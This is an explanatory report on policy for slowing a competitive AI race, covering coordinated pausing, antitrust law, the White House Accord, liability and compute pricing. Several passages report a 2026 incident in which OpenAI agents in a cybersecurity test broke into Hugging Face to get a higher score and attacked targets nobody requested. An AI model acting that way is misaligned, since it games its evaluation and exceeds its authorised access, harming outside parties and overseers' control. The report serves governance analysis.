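An early deal could lock in how enormous wealth is divided before anyone understands what they are giving up. Any insurance contract looks bad to one side in hindsight, but a deal like this could be foolish from the start. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Governments could make a similar mistake, particularly if they relied on advice from AI systems they didn't understand.

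Forethought suggests safeguards, including tests of understanding, a cap of perhaps 10% on the share of their future resources that individuals can stake, and clauses that let a later AI judge void an unwise deal. These safeguards also make promises less useful for slowing a race. A winner that wanted to escape its promise would first try to use the voiding clause, and a 10% cap on what developers could promise would leave the loser far short of the 36 needed in the two-developer example. Forethought also suggests that deals could settle who owns future resources without settling how anyone uses them. Competitors would still know what they would keep, and there would be more room for wiser decisions later about how to use it.

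### Asking the winner's AI to reward restraint

Another proposal, from decision theory (the study of rational choice), tries to avoid relying on courts or treaties. Alice and Bob run rival companies, and each hopes to build a superintelligence that does what its owner wants. Alice resolves to slow down. If she wins anyway, she will have her AI work out whether Bob also slowed down and would have shared his winnings. If so, she will give him a share that reflects his chance of winning. Bob can't fool a superintelligence, so he can collect only by slowing down and actually being willing to share. Alice is in the same position if Bob wins.

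The proposal relies on logical decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were setting a policy that others can predict. On this view, Alice should pay after winning because being someone who would pay earns her a share in the cases where she loses.

Critics object that neither competitor can show in advance that it would keep its promise to share. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain if Alice and Bob both speed up, that one who speeds up alone wins 80% of the time, and that each wins half the time if both slow down. Getting everything is worth 1 to each, getting half is worth 0.9, and getting nothing is worth 0. If they trust each other to slow down and share, each expects 0.9, which beats the 0.8 from speeding up alone and keeping everything. But if Alice thinks there is only a 25% chance that Bob would share, slowing down is worth 0.6 to her, even if she keeps everything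 when she wins and learns that he would not have shared. She would need to be more than 75% confident that he would share before she slowed down.

Alice can see whether Bob slows down, but he can't share until he has won, and by then he has no selfish reason to. Someone else might even be in charge. The winner can use the superintelligence to check whether the loser was sincere, but Alice has to decide whether to trust Bob before it exists. Bob will share if he truly follows logical decision theory, but Alice can't tell whether he does, and if her doubts lead her to race, Bob has less reason to hold back.

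Alice and Bob could instead each publicly promise to share if the other is bound to do the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a set of such one-sided promises can be equivalent to a joint agreement. They could build the promises into their AI systems before the race ends and let outsiders inspect the systems, but the inspectors would need to be able to tell whether the winner would actually use those systems.

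## Agreements between companies to slow down

A promise to slow down is easier to enforce than a promise to share the prize, provided companies notice cheating in time. The promise to slow down takes effect immediately, so if one company cheats, its rivals can still speed up again. The winner would have to share the prize after the race, when nobody can punish it for refusing.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company's conditions were that several well-funded developers in more than one country stop on the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. A 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, had called for a six-month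 pause but included no such conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

A workable agreement has to settle what triggers the slowdown, which work must stop, how companies check one another, what happens to a company that cheats, and when work can start again.

### Coordinated pausing

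*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed the most developed scheme of this kind. Under the scheme, each company would test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, the company would stop work on it. The other companies would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models.

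The trigger for a pause is hard to define because it has to be high enough to keep pauses rare and low enough to catch real danger. Alaga and Schuett do not specify the level. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but experts can easily agree on that principle while disagreeing about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

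The pause covers training and releasing the failed model and any similar ones. Companies also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They can't offer frontier models for download, because they couldn't restrict access to copies people had already made. "Similar" could mean similar in size, design, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let a rival keep going by changing its design slightly, but a broad one could stop the whole industry over one company's mistake.

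During the pause, the company isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

The scheme would have suited an incident in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a higher score. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. Under coordinated pausing, OpenAI would also have had to notify its rivals, including Anthropic and Google, and they would have had to stop work on similar models. OpenAI would then not have fallen behind them by pausing.

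### Who runs the pause

Companies could run the scheme in several ways. Alaga and Schuett compare these three with a fourth, in which the law requires the pause.

| | Voluntary | Contract between companies | Shared auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | The company, an outsider or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor |
| How rivals learn of a failure | The company publishes its results | The company tells them | The auditor tells them |
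| Who checks that work has stopped | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | The other companies | The auditor |
| What a cheat risks | Bad publicity | An agreed fine | A claim for breach of contract |
| Who decides when work restarts | Each company for itself | The companies together | The auditor |

The voluntary form is closest to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Public pressure works only if companies publish bad results, and the prospect of that pressure gives them a reason to hide those results. A company could also choose tests that it knows its models will pass.

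A contract makes cheating expensive, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would sign one. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to force a company to keep its promise. They usually make it pay damages instead, so a company could decide that racing was worth paying them.

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is close to the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. Every company would face the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor would see enough of the models to notice at least some cheating. But one auditor's judgement could cost several companies billions of dollars in revenue, so they might sign only if their main rivals did too.

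The auditor must also know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two versions, but companies often update their models after release, and each update would need another check.

### How large a fine would have to be

Alaga and Schuett suggest linking penalties to revenue so that a breach becomes prohibitively expensive. The fine needed depends on what the loser keeps, as the earlier game between developers A and B shows. If the winner takes all 100, a developer that rushes while its rival paces expects 70 instead of 45, so the fine would have to exceed 25 for it to prefer pacing. Rushing also gains it 25 if the rival rushes, so the same fine would work in both cases.

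| Loser keeps | Gain from breaking the pause | Minimum fine if every breach comes to light | Minimum fine if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 20 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | None | None | None |

Companies that had already agreed to pool some of their winnings could maintain an agreement to slow down with weaker penalties and less inspection.

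If the AI in the example were worth $1 trillion, the fine would have to exceed $250 billion when the loser keeps nothing, but only $40 billion when it keeps 30%. Few companies could pay $250 billion, and raising a fine above what a company owns adds no deterrence. Fines may therefore not stop start-ups that have staked everything on winning from breaking a pausing contract, even if courts are willing to impose them.

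### Using a pause against rivals

Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, and that a lagging one might want a pause so that it could catch up. They recommend open testing and protection for whistleblowers to guard against faked test failures.

Who gains from a pause depends on what it covers. If every company has to stop where it is, the leader stays in front, but if the limit applies only to the most capable models, laggards can keep advancing until they reach it. The leader and the laggards would therefore push for different terms, and push harder the more they stood to lose by finishing second.

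If companies spend a pause improving their methods on small models, capabilities could jump as soon as large training runs resume. Some safety research also improves capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it more capable as well as better behaved. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power that companies can use for safety work during a pause, though this would also slow the work that the pause is meant to allow.

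In 2023, some people thought others worried too much that Chinese companies would catch up during an American pause. They expected pauses to be short, export controls on chips to hold China back, and Chinese companies to have little incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason looks wrong after Kimi K3.

### The September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for a steady slowdown instead of a series of stops. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

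Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

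The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
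3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. For the third step, Amodei thought that a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, that joint testing of models before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

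Embedded evaluators could provide the verification that Anthropic asked for in June. They would also see a company's unreleased work, where companies are tempted to cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But evaluators can't make a company slow down unless it has accepted a limit, and only the second step would create a limit that applies to its rivals.

Rival company heads endorsed the plan within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. These statements may have helped create the common knowledge that an assurance game requires, but they did not settle how much any company would slow down.

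David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal would look like an attempt to get rules that suited them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

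Amodei also accepted that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. The best available estimate of that lead is seven or eight months. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays AI by a year or less still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. If these numbers are right, most of the danger would remain even if the second step succeeded completely.

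### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers today's leading models, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). No Chinese company signed.

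The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

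The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord lacks most of the commitments in coordinated pausing. It sets no limit on speed, requires no company to stop because of a test result, and has no penalty for companies that ignore it. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to warn its rivals. Under the Accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a joint commitment.

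Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

Under self-regulation, an internal team can find a problem without being able to make anyone act on it. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee could help with that, but the company's directors also answer to shareholders who want it to win.

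Public opinion may put some pressure on the companies to keep their promise. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would be on it.

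The Accord could still become useful. If the companies that build models chose the same auditor, let it warn the others about one company's failures, and agreed to stop when warned, they would have something close to the scheme that Alaga and Schuett prefer.

### What Anthropic did alone

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also slow frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without human help. Amodei still opposed a complete stop, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

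According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh adds that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to every new model, it limits how many generations can build on one another in a year. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's own 14-day rule therefore does little at the present pace of development, and would still allow very fast progress if AI took over the work. The longer wait could prevent a sudden acceleration, but it would need to bind every leading company.

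The six-week delay is a real but small disadvantage. By Gan's formulas, if one of three tied labs delayed that long while the other two kept their pace, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public, and its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish restraint.

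Anthropic can reverse these steps at any time. No group of companies has agreed to a common limit on speed, and the proposed laws and global agreements have not been adopted.

### When rivals do not match a company's safeguards

Companies' safety policies have become more dependent on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

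Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy, dropping that commitment and separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its offer in June to pause if others did is consistent with this change.

A clause of this kind makes it easier for a company to be cautious, because it knows it won't have to hold back while a reckless rival takes the market. But it also allows one careless release to weaken safeguards at other companies. If several companies have such clauses, each may relax its safeguards a little in response to the last, even though none wanted to move first. An agreement with a fixed minimum standard would prevent this, but companies that agree to withhold products may be breaking the law.

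### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification.

Agreements to limit output are per se illegal, so if carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, a court would not consider their reasons. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause takes much the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

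Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that their profession was an exception.

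AI companies might have a better case. The engineers wanted to stop customers from choosing on price, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. Competition gives developers little reason to protect those people (the hazard externality). Felstead thinks a court might therefore view a monitored pause more favorably if it begins only after a failed test, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

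Successful plaintiffs can collect treble damages, so customers who proved a loss of $10 billion could receive $30 billion from the companies. State attorneys general could also sue even if Trump approved a pause, because they don't have to follow the federal government's decisions about which cases to bring.

The law also discourages companies from designing a pause well. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. But when companies make firm commitments, notify and inspect one another, and penalise cheats, they create evidence of an agreement. Felstead calls this the real quagmire, because a pause without those features probably won't hold.

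European law creates a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. A company that broke a pausing contract could therefore argue that it owed no fine because the contract had never been valid.

### Ways around the obstacle

Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make separate commitments without discussing them, and let an auditor relay warnings so that competitors never talk to each other. Felstead considers the auditor version easier to defend than a direct contract, but not legally safe. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, which a court could regard as a joint restriction.

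Companies could also watch one another and slow down only for as long as their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on this, since the only punishment for cheating is that everyone starts racing again. This arrangement needs no contract or fine, so it carries less legal risk, but it works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing.

This helps explain why Altman could say that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model. But a shared speed limit requires companies to agree, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

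Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on safety. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Clearer guidelines might encourage companies to cooperate, but state attorneys general could still take them to court.

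Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, which avoids most of the antitrust problem. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. In the November principles, Amodei asks for legislation of this general kind, which would also bind companies that would never sign an agreement.

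## Safety rules, speed limits, liability and compute prices

A law can bind every developer at once with little antitrust risk, but Congress would have to decide what to require. It could order companies to do more safety work, limit how fast they advance, make them pay for unsafe conduct or the harm it causes, or change the price of computing power. These measures change competing companies' incentives in different ways, and some can speed up the race.

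### Requiring more safety work

In Gan's model, three racing labs each put 5% of their compute into safety research. The table shows the effects of a rule that raises that share.

| Compute each lab must spend on safety | Compute racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance if a common rule also sets their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
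| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs respond to a stricter safety rule by racing faster. The extra safety research reduces the danger, so a month of delay prevents less harm and labs have less reason to wait. With safety at 25%, the takeoff lasts about 16 months instead of 18. Under Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if labs had kept capability research at half their compute. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

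A speed limit prevents labs from responding to a safety rule by speeding up, so even capping capability research at today's 50% of compute would help if combined with the 25% safety rule. If the cap were 10% and safety stayed at 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be 52%, slightly lower than with five times as much safety work. The takeoff would last about ten months longer.

Labs would probably speed up less than the model predicts. The model's labs earn nothing from current customers, so in the bottom row they stop serving them. A real company needs revenue from its customers, so it would have to take some of the extra safety compute out of capability research.

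The White House Accord requires audits but doesn't limit each company's pace, so it has the weakness of a safety rule without a speed limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the labs in Gan's model would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 66%, compared with 63% if they had kept capability research at 50%.

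Neither a safety rule nor a speed limit gives a losing lab any of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the loser still ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. But a speed limit leaves labs more compute to serve customers, so a lab that later loses could earn more in the meantime.

### Sanctions and rewards when developers copy success

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choice, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes that they copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs. Some always take precautions and others never do. Developers compare earnings and are more likely to adopt another developer's strategy the more that developer has earned.

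Much as in the online experiment described earlier, each round brings a small income, the winner gets a large prize, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If victory is near, the prize matters far more than the income. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round when the risk of disaster is 60%, scaled so that each developer in a safe pair gets 1.

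| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe rival, so it wins the whole prize instead of half, and 1.5 times as quickly. Without the risk of disaster, its payoff would be 3 times what it would get by also playing safe. The risk reduces that to 1.2 times, so unsafe play still spreads, even though two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones.

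If developers who skip precautions move s times as fast as those who take them, developers as a group do better with precautions when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But precautions spread by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation can make developers better off when the risk is between the two. Above 78%, developers learn to take precautions without regulation. Below 33%, they gain more from speed than they lose in disasters, so Han and colleagues consider rules against skipping precautions to be over-regulation.

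When victory is distant, the income from each round matters more than the prize. Suppose the risk of disaster is still 60%, and unsafe developers have a 10% chance of being caught in each round and lose that round's income if they are. With the model's other numbers, each developer in a safe pair earns 1 unit a round after paying for precautions, while an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about 0.86. Safe play then spreads without regulation. If the risk of disaster is low, developers in a long race may be more cautious than is good for them as a group.

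A developer could also start by acting safely and then copy its rival's last move. This strategy does well in a long race but doesn't help when victory is near, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and stays there. Hidden progress causes a similar problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that play safe and also punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. They might report misconduct or refuse to collaborate, which also slows the punisher. The table applies the paper's formula to a race of 100 steps in which a sanction slows both developers by the same amount.

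| Cut in the unsafe developer's speed | Risk of disaster above which punishers displace unsafe developers |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Half | 67% |
| Three quarters | 56% |
| All | 33% |

A sanction that stops the offender works wherever regulation is useful, even if it also stops the punisher. Taking an offender's income for the round in which it is caught makes no difference when victory is near. In a short race, a regulator should therefore suspend an offender's training rather than rely on fines linked to current revenue.

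Sanctions cause over-regulation when they slow the punisher a little and the offender a lot. Careful developers then become faster than reckless ones, and safe development spreads even if the risk of disaster is low. Rewards that speed up safe rivals avoid this problem, but they work only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. Developers that give rewards also remain rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows the level of risk, and sanctions when it is clearly high.

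An AI catastrophe would harm people who never entered the race, so that advice better suits a technology whose failure mainly ruins its maker. Han and colleagues find that the limits for a short race stay the same if competitors share the harm. But even if developers gain on average from a race with a 30% chance of catastrophe, that does not make the risk acceptable to everyone else. If outsiders' losses count, regulators should be more willing to use sanctions while the risk is uncertain. The models also leave out users. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for research on when users' trust slows or speeds up a risky race, and on how public failures change developers' incentives.

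Penalizing a reckless leader could let a careful competitor overtake it, and rewarding that competitor could give it knowledge or staff. These measures can change who wins, but the loser still gets none of the prize.

### Making developers liable for a catastrophe

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines how large that payment would have to be. In its model, two developers can each deploy an AI worth V that works with probability π. Deployment costs I, and if the AI fails, both developers lose D. If the first to deploy gets all the value, it expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. Both expect the same loss from failure, so a developer that thinks its rival is about to deploy does better by going first whenever πV is greater than I.

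Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of working, deployment costs 10 and failure costs each developer 200. Deploying first is better than letting a rival do so if a working AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a working AI is worth 50, a developer expects to lose 10 by deploying and 40 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. A higher cost of failure widens the region because it raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

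This trap depends on each developer expecting the other to deploy. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 10. A developer that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, as in the assurance game.

Liability adds a cost that only the deploying developer pays. Tan finds that it has to reach 2D, or 400 in the example, for the developer to deploy only if the AI is worth more than 112.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two developers taken together. By the same formulas, a liability of 200 would lower that threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment breaks even before counting the liability. Neither liability figure includes harm to anyone outside the race. Including it would raise the liability to the total loss suffered by everyone in the world.

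No company could pay damages that large, and liability beyond what a company owns adds no deterrence. The same is true of fines for breaking a pause. After the worst kind of catastrophe, there might be no company, court or claimant left.

Tan proposes collecting the money in advance. Before deploying, a developer would put a deposit into escrow or a catastrophe bond. It would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Because the loss would be certain, the deposit could be smaller. In Tan's example, a certain loss of 80 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 400. Tan accepts that even rich countries could not post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin, but smaller deposits would still discourage unsafe deployment. They would work best against disasters that people could survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

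A leader might still give up the deposit if winning brought it complete dominance. A company that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first. Suppose it would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and thinks its AI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has 70%. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 20. The company most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to deploy.

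Liability can be smaller if the loser keeps some of the AI's value. The next table applies Tan's formulas to the same example and shows the liability needed to delay deployment until it benefits the two developers combined.

| Loser's part of the AI's value | Liability needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 400 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 25% | 175 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 44% | 0 |

Letting the loser keep a quarter cuts the necessary liability by more than half, which brings it closer to what a company could pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed by gains from the race, to speed up safety research. But the companies most willing to take risks could refuse to join.

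Liability is the only measure compared here that could pay people outside the race directly, provided they survive the harm and the developer has money left. It does not give losing companies a share of the prize. Deposits could also make it harder for companies that are behind to compete, because a start-up would struggle to set aside a sum that Google could easily afford.

### Changing the price of compute

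Governments can influence the price of compute through taxes and subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. For identical developers, dearer compute raises safety only if

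θ > α/β.

Here α is the percentage by which safety improves when a developer spends 1% more compute on safety, and β is the equivalent for performance. θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%, since more capable systems may be harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise leads a developer to halve the compute it uses for each purpose. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, because the weaker system is much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. A compute tax would therefore help only if growing capabilities make safety difficult enough.

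Nobody has measured θ for today's frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improved similarly with size, but this is weak evidence about agents that can break into company networks.

A government could also charge developers different prices for compute. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster almost impossible. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend heavily on safety without risking losing the race. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely if rivals neglect safety to keep up.

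The best choice of developer to subsidise depends on who can cause a disaster and on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When θ is moderate, subsidising the more productive developer is best. When θ is high, a moderate subsidy to any developer reduces safety. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is better than subsidising its rival. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes the race more dangerous.

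Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove that they always hold. Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the race, although in reality a large change in the price of compute could cause them to.

The large subsidy protects people from a disaster by leaving laggards almost no chance of winning, and a loser in this model gets nothing. A tax on all compute would be hardest on developers with little capital. A government could use the revenue to compensate them or people outside the race, but a higher compute price alone would not compensate anyone.

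### The bills before Congress

None of the four main federal proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Safety evaluations, without binding federal standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A licence before a company can release an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Safety standards, limits on speed, and liability | Discussion draft |
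| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September |

The first three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have independent organisations check companies' models. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress should require every company to have independent monitors. If companies needed a licence only to release a model, they could still race to develop models internally.

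The draft SAFE AI Act would deal with that problem more directly. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before the company used them internally or released them. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing new models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

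The Commerce Secretary would get the power to order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's baseline.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reduce the incentive to race by outlawing the technology that companies are racing to build. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the government could enforce the ban, American companies would no longer have to fear that a domestic rival would build superintelligence first. But a US law could not stop a Chinese developer from continuing.

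These proposals would do little to share the gains from AI with those who fall behind. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act set requirements according to a developer's size. Lighter requirements could help smaller developers that are behind keep competing, but they could also let a small developer take more risks. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act draft could compensate people harmed by an AI system, but a worker who lost a job to a system that worked as intended would probably get nothing. Helping that worker would take other laws, such as taxes on AI wealth.

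Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills in Congress had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January, when the next Congress convenes. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI laws, which, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place.

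## How the number of competitors changes the outcome

Laws can also change how many developers there are, for example by blocking mergers or helping smaller companies get chips. Developers may race less hard when they have fewer competitors. But a company that drops out loses its chance at the prize, and a winner with fewer rivals to fear or depend on has less reason to share it.

### Models in which extra developers add danger

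In Gan's model, racing labs keep speeding up until V, the hazard removed by one more month of delay, reaches 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. An extra lab raises this limit because each lab's pace contributes a smaller share of the total danger and each lab has one more rival whose customers it could win.

This calculation assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a fourth lab would make the other three less dangerous. That is hard to believe, and Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds its own hazard. The approximate figures in the last two columns come from Gan's formulas.

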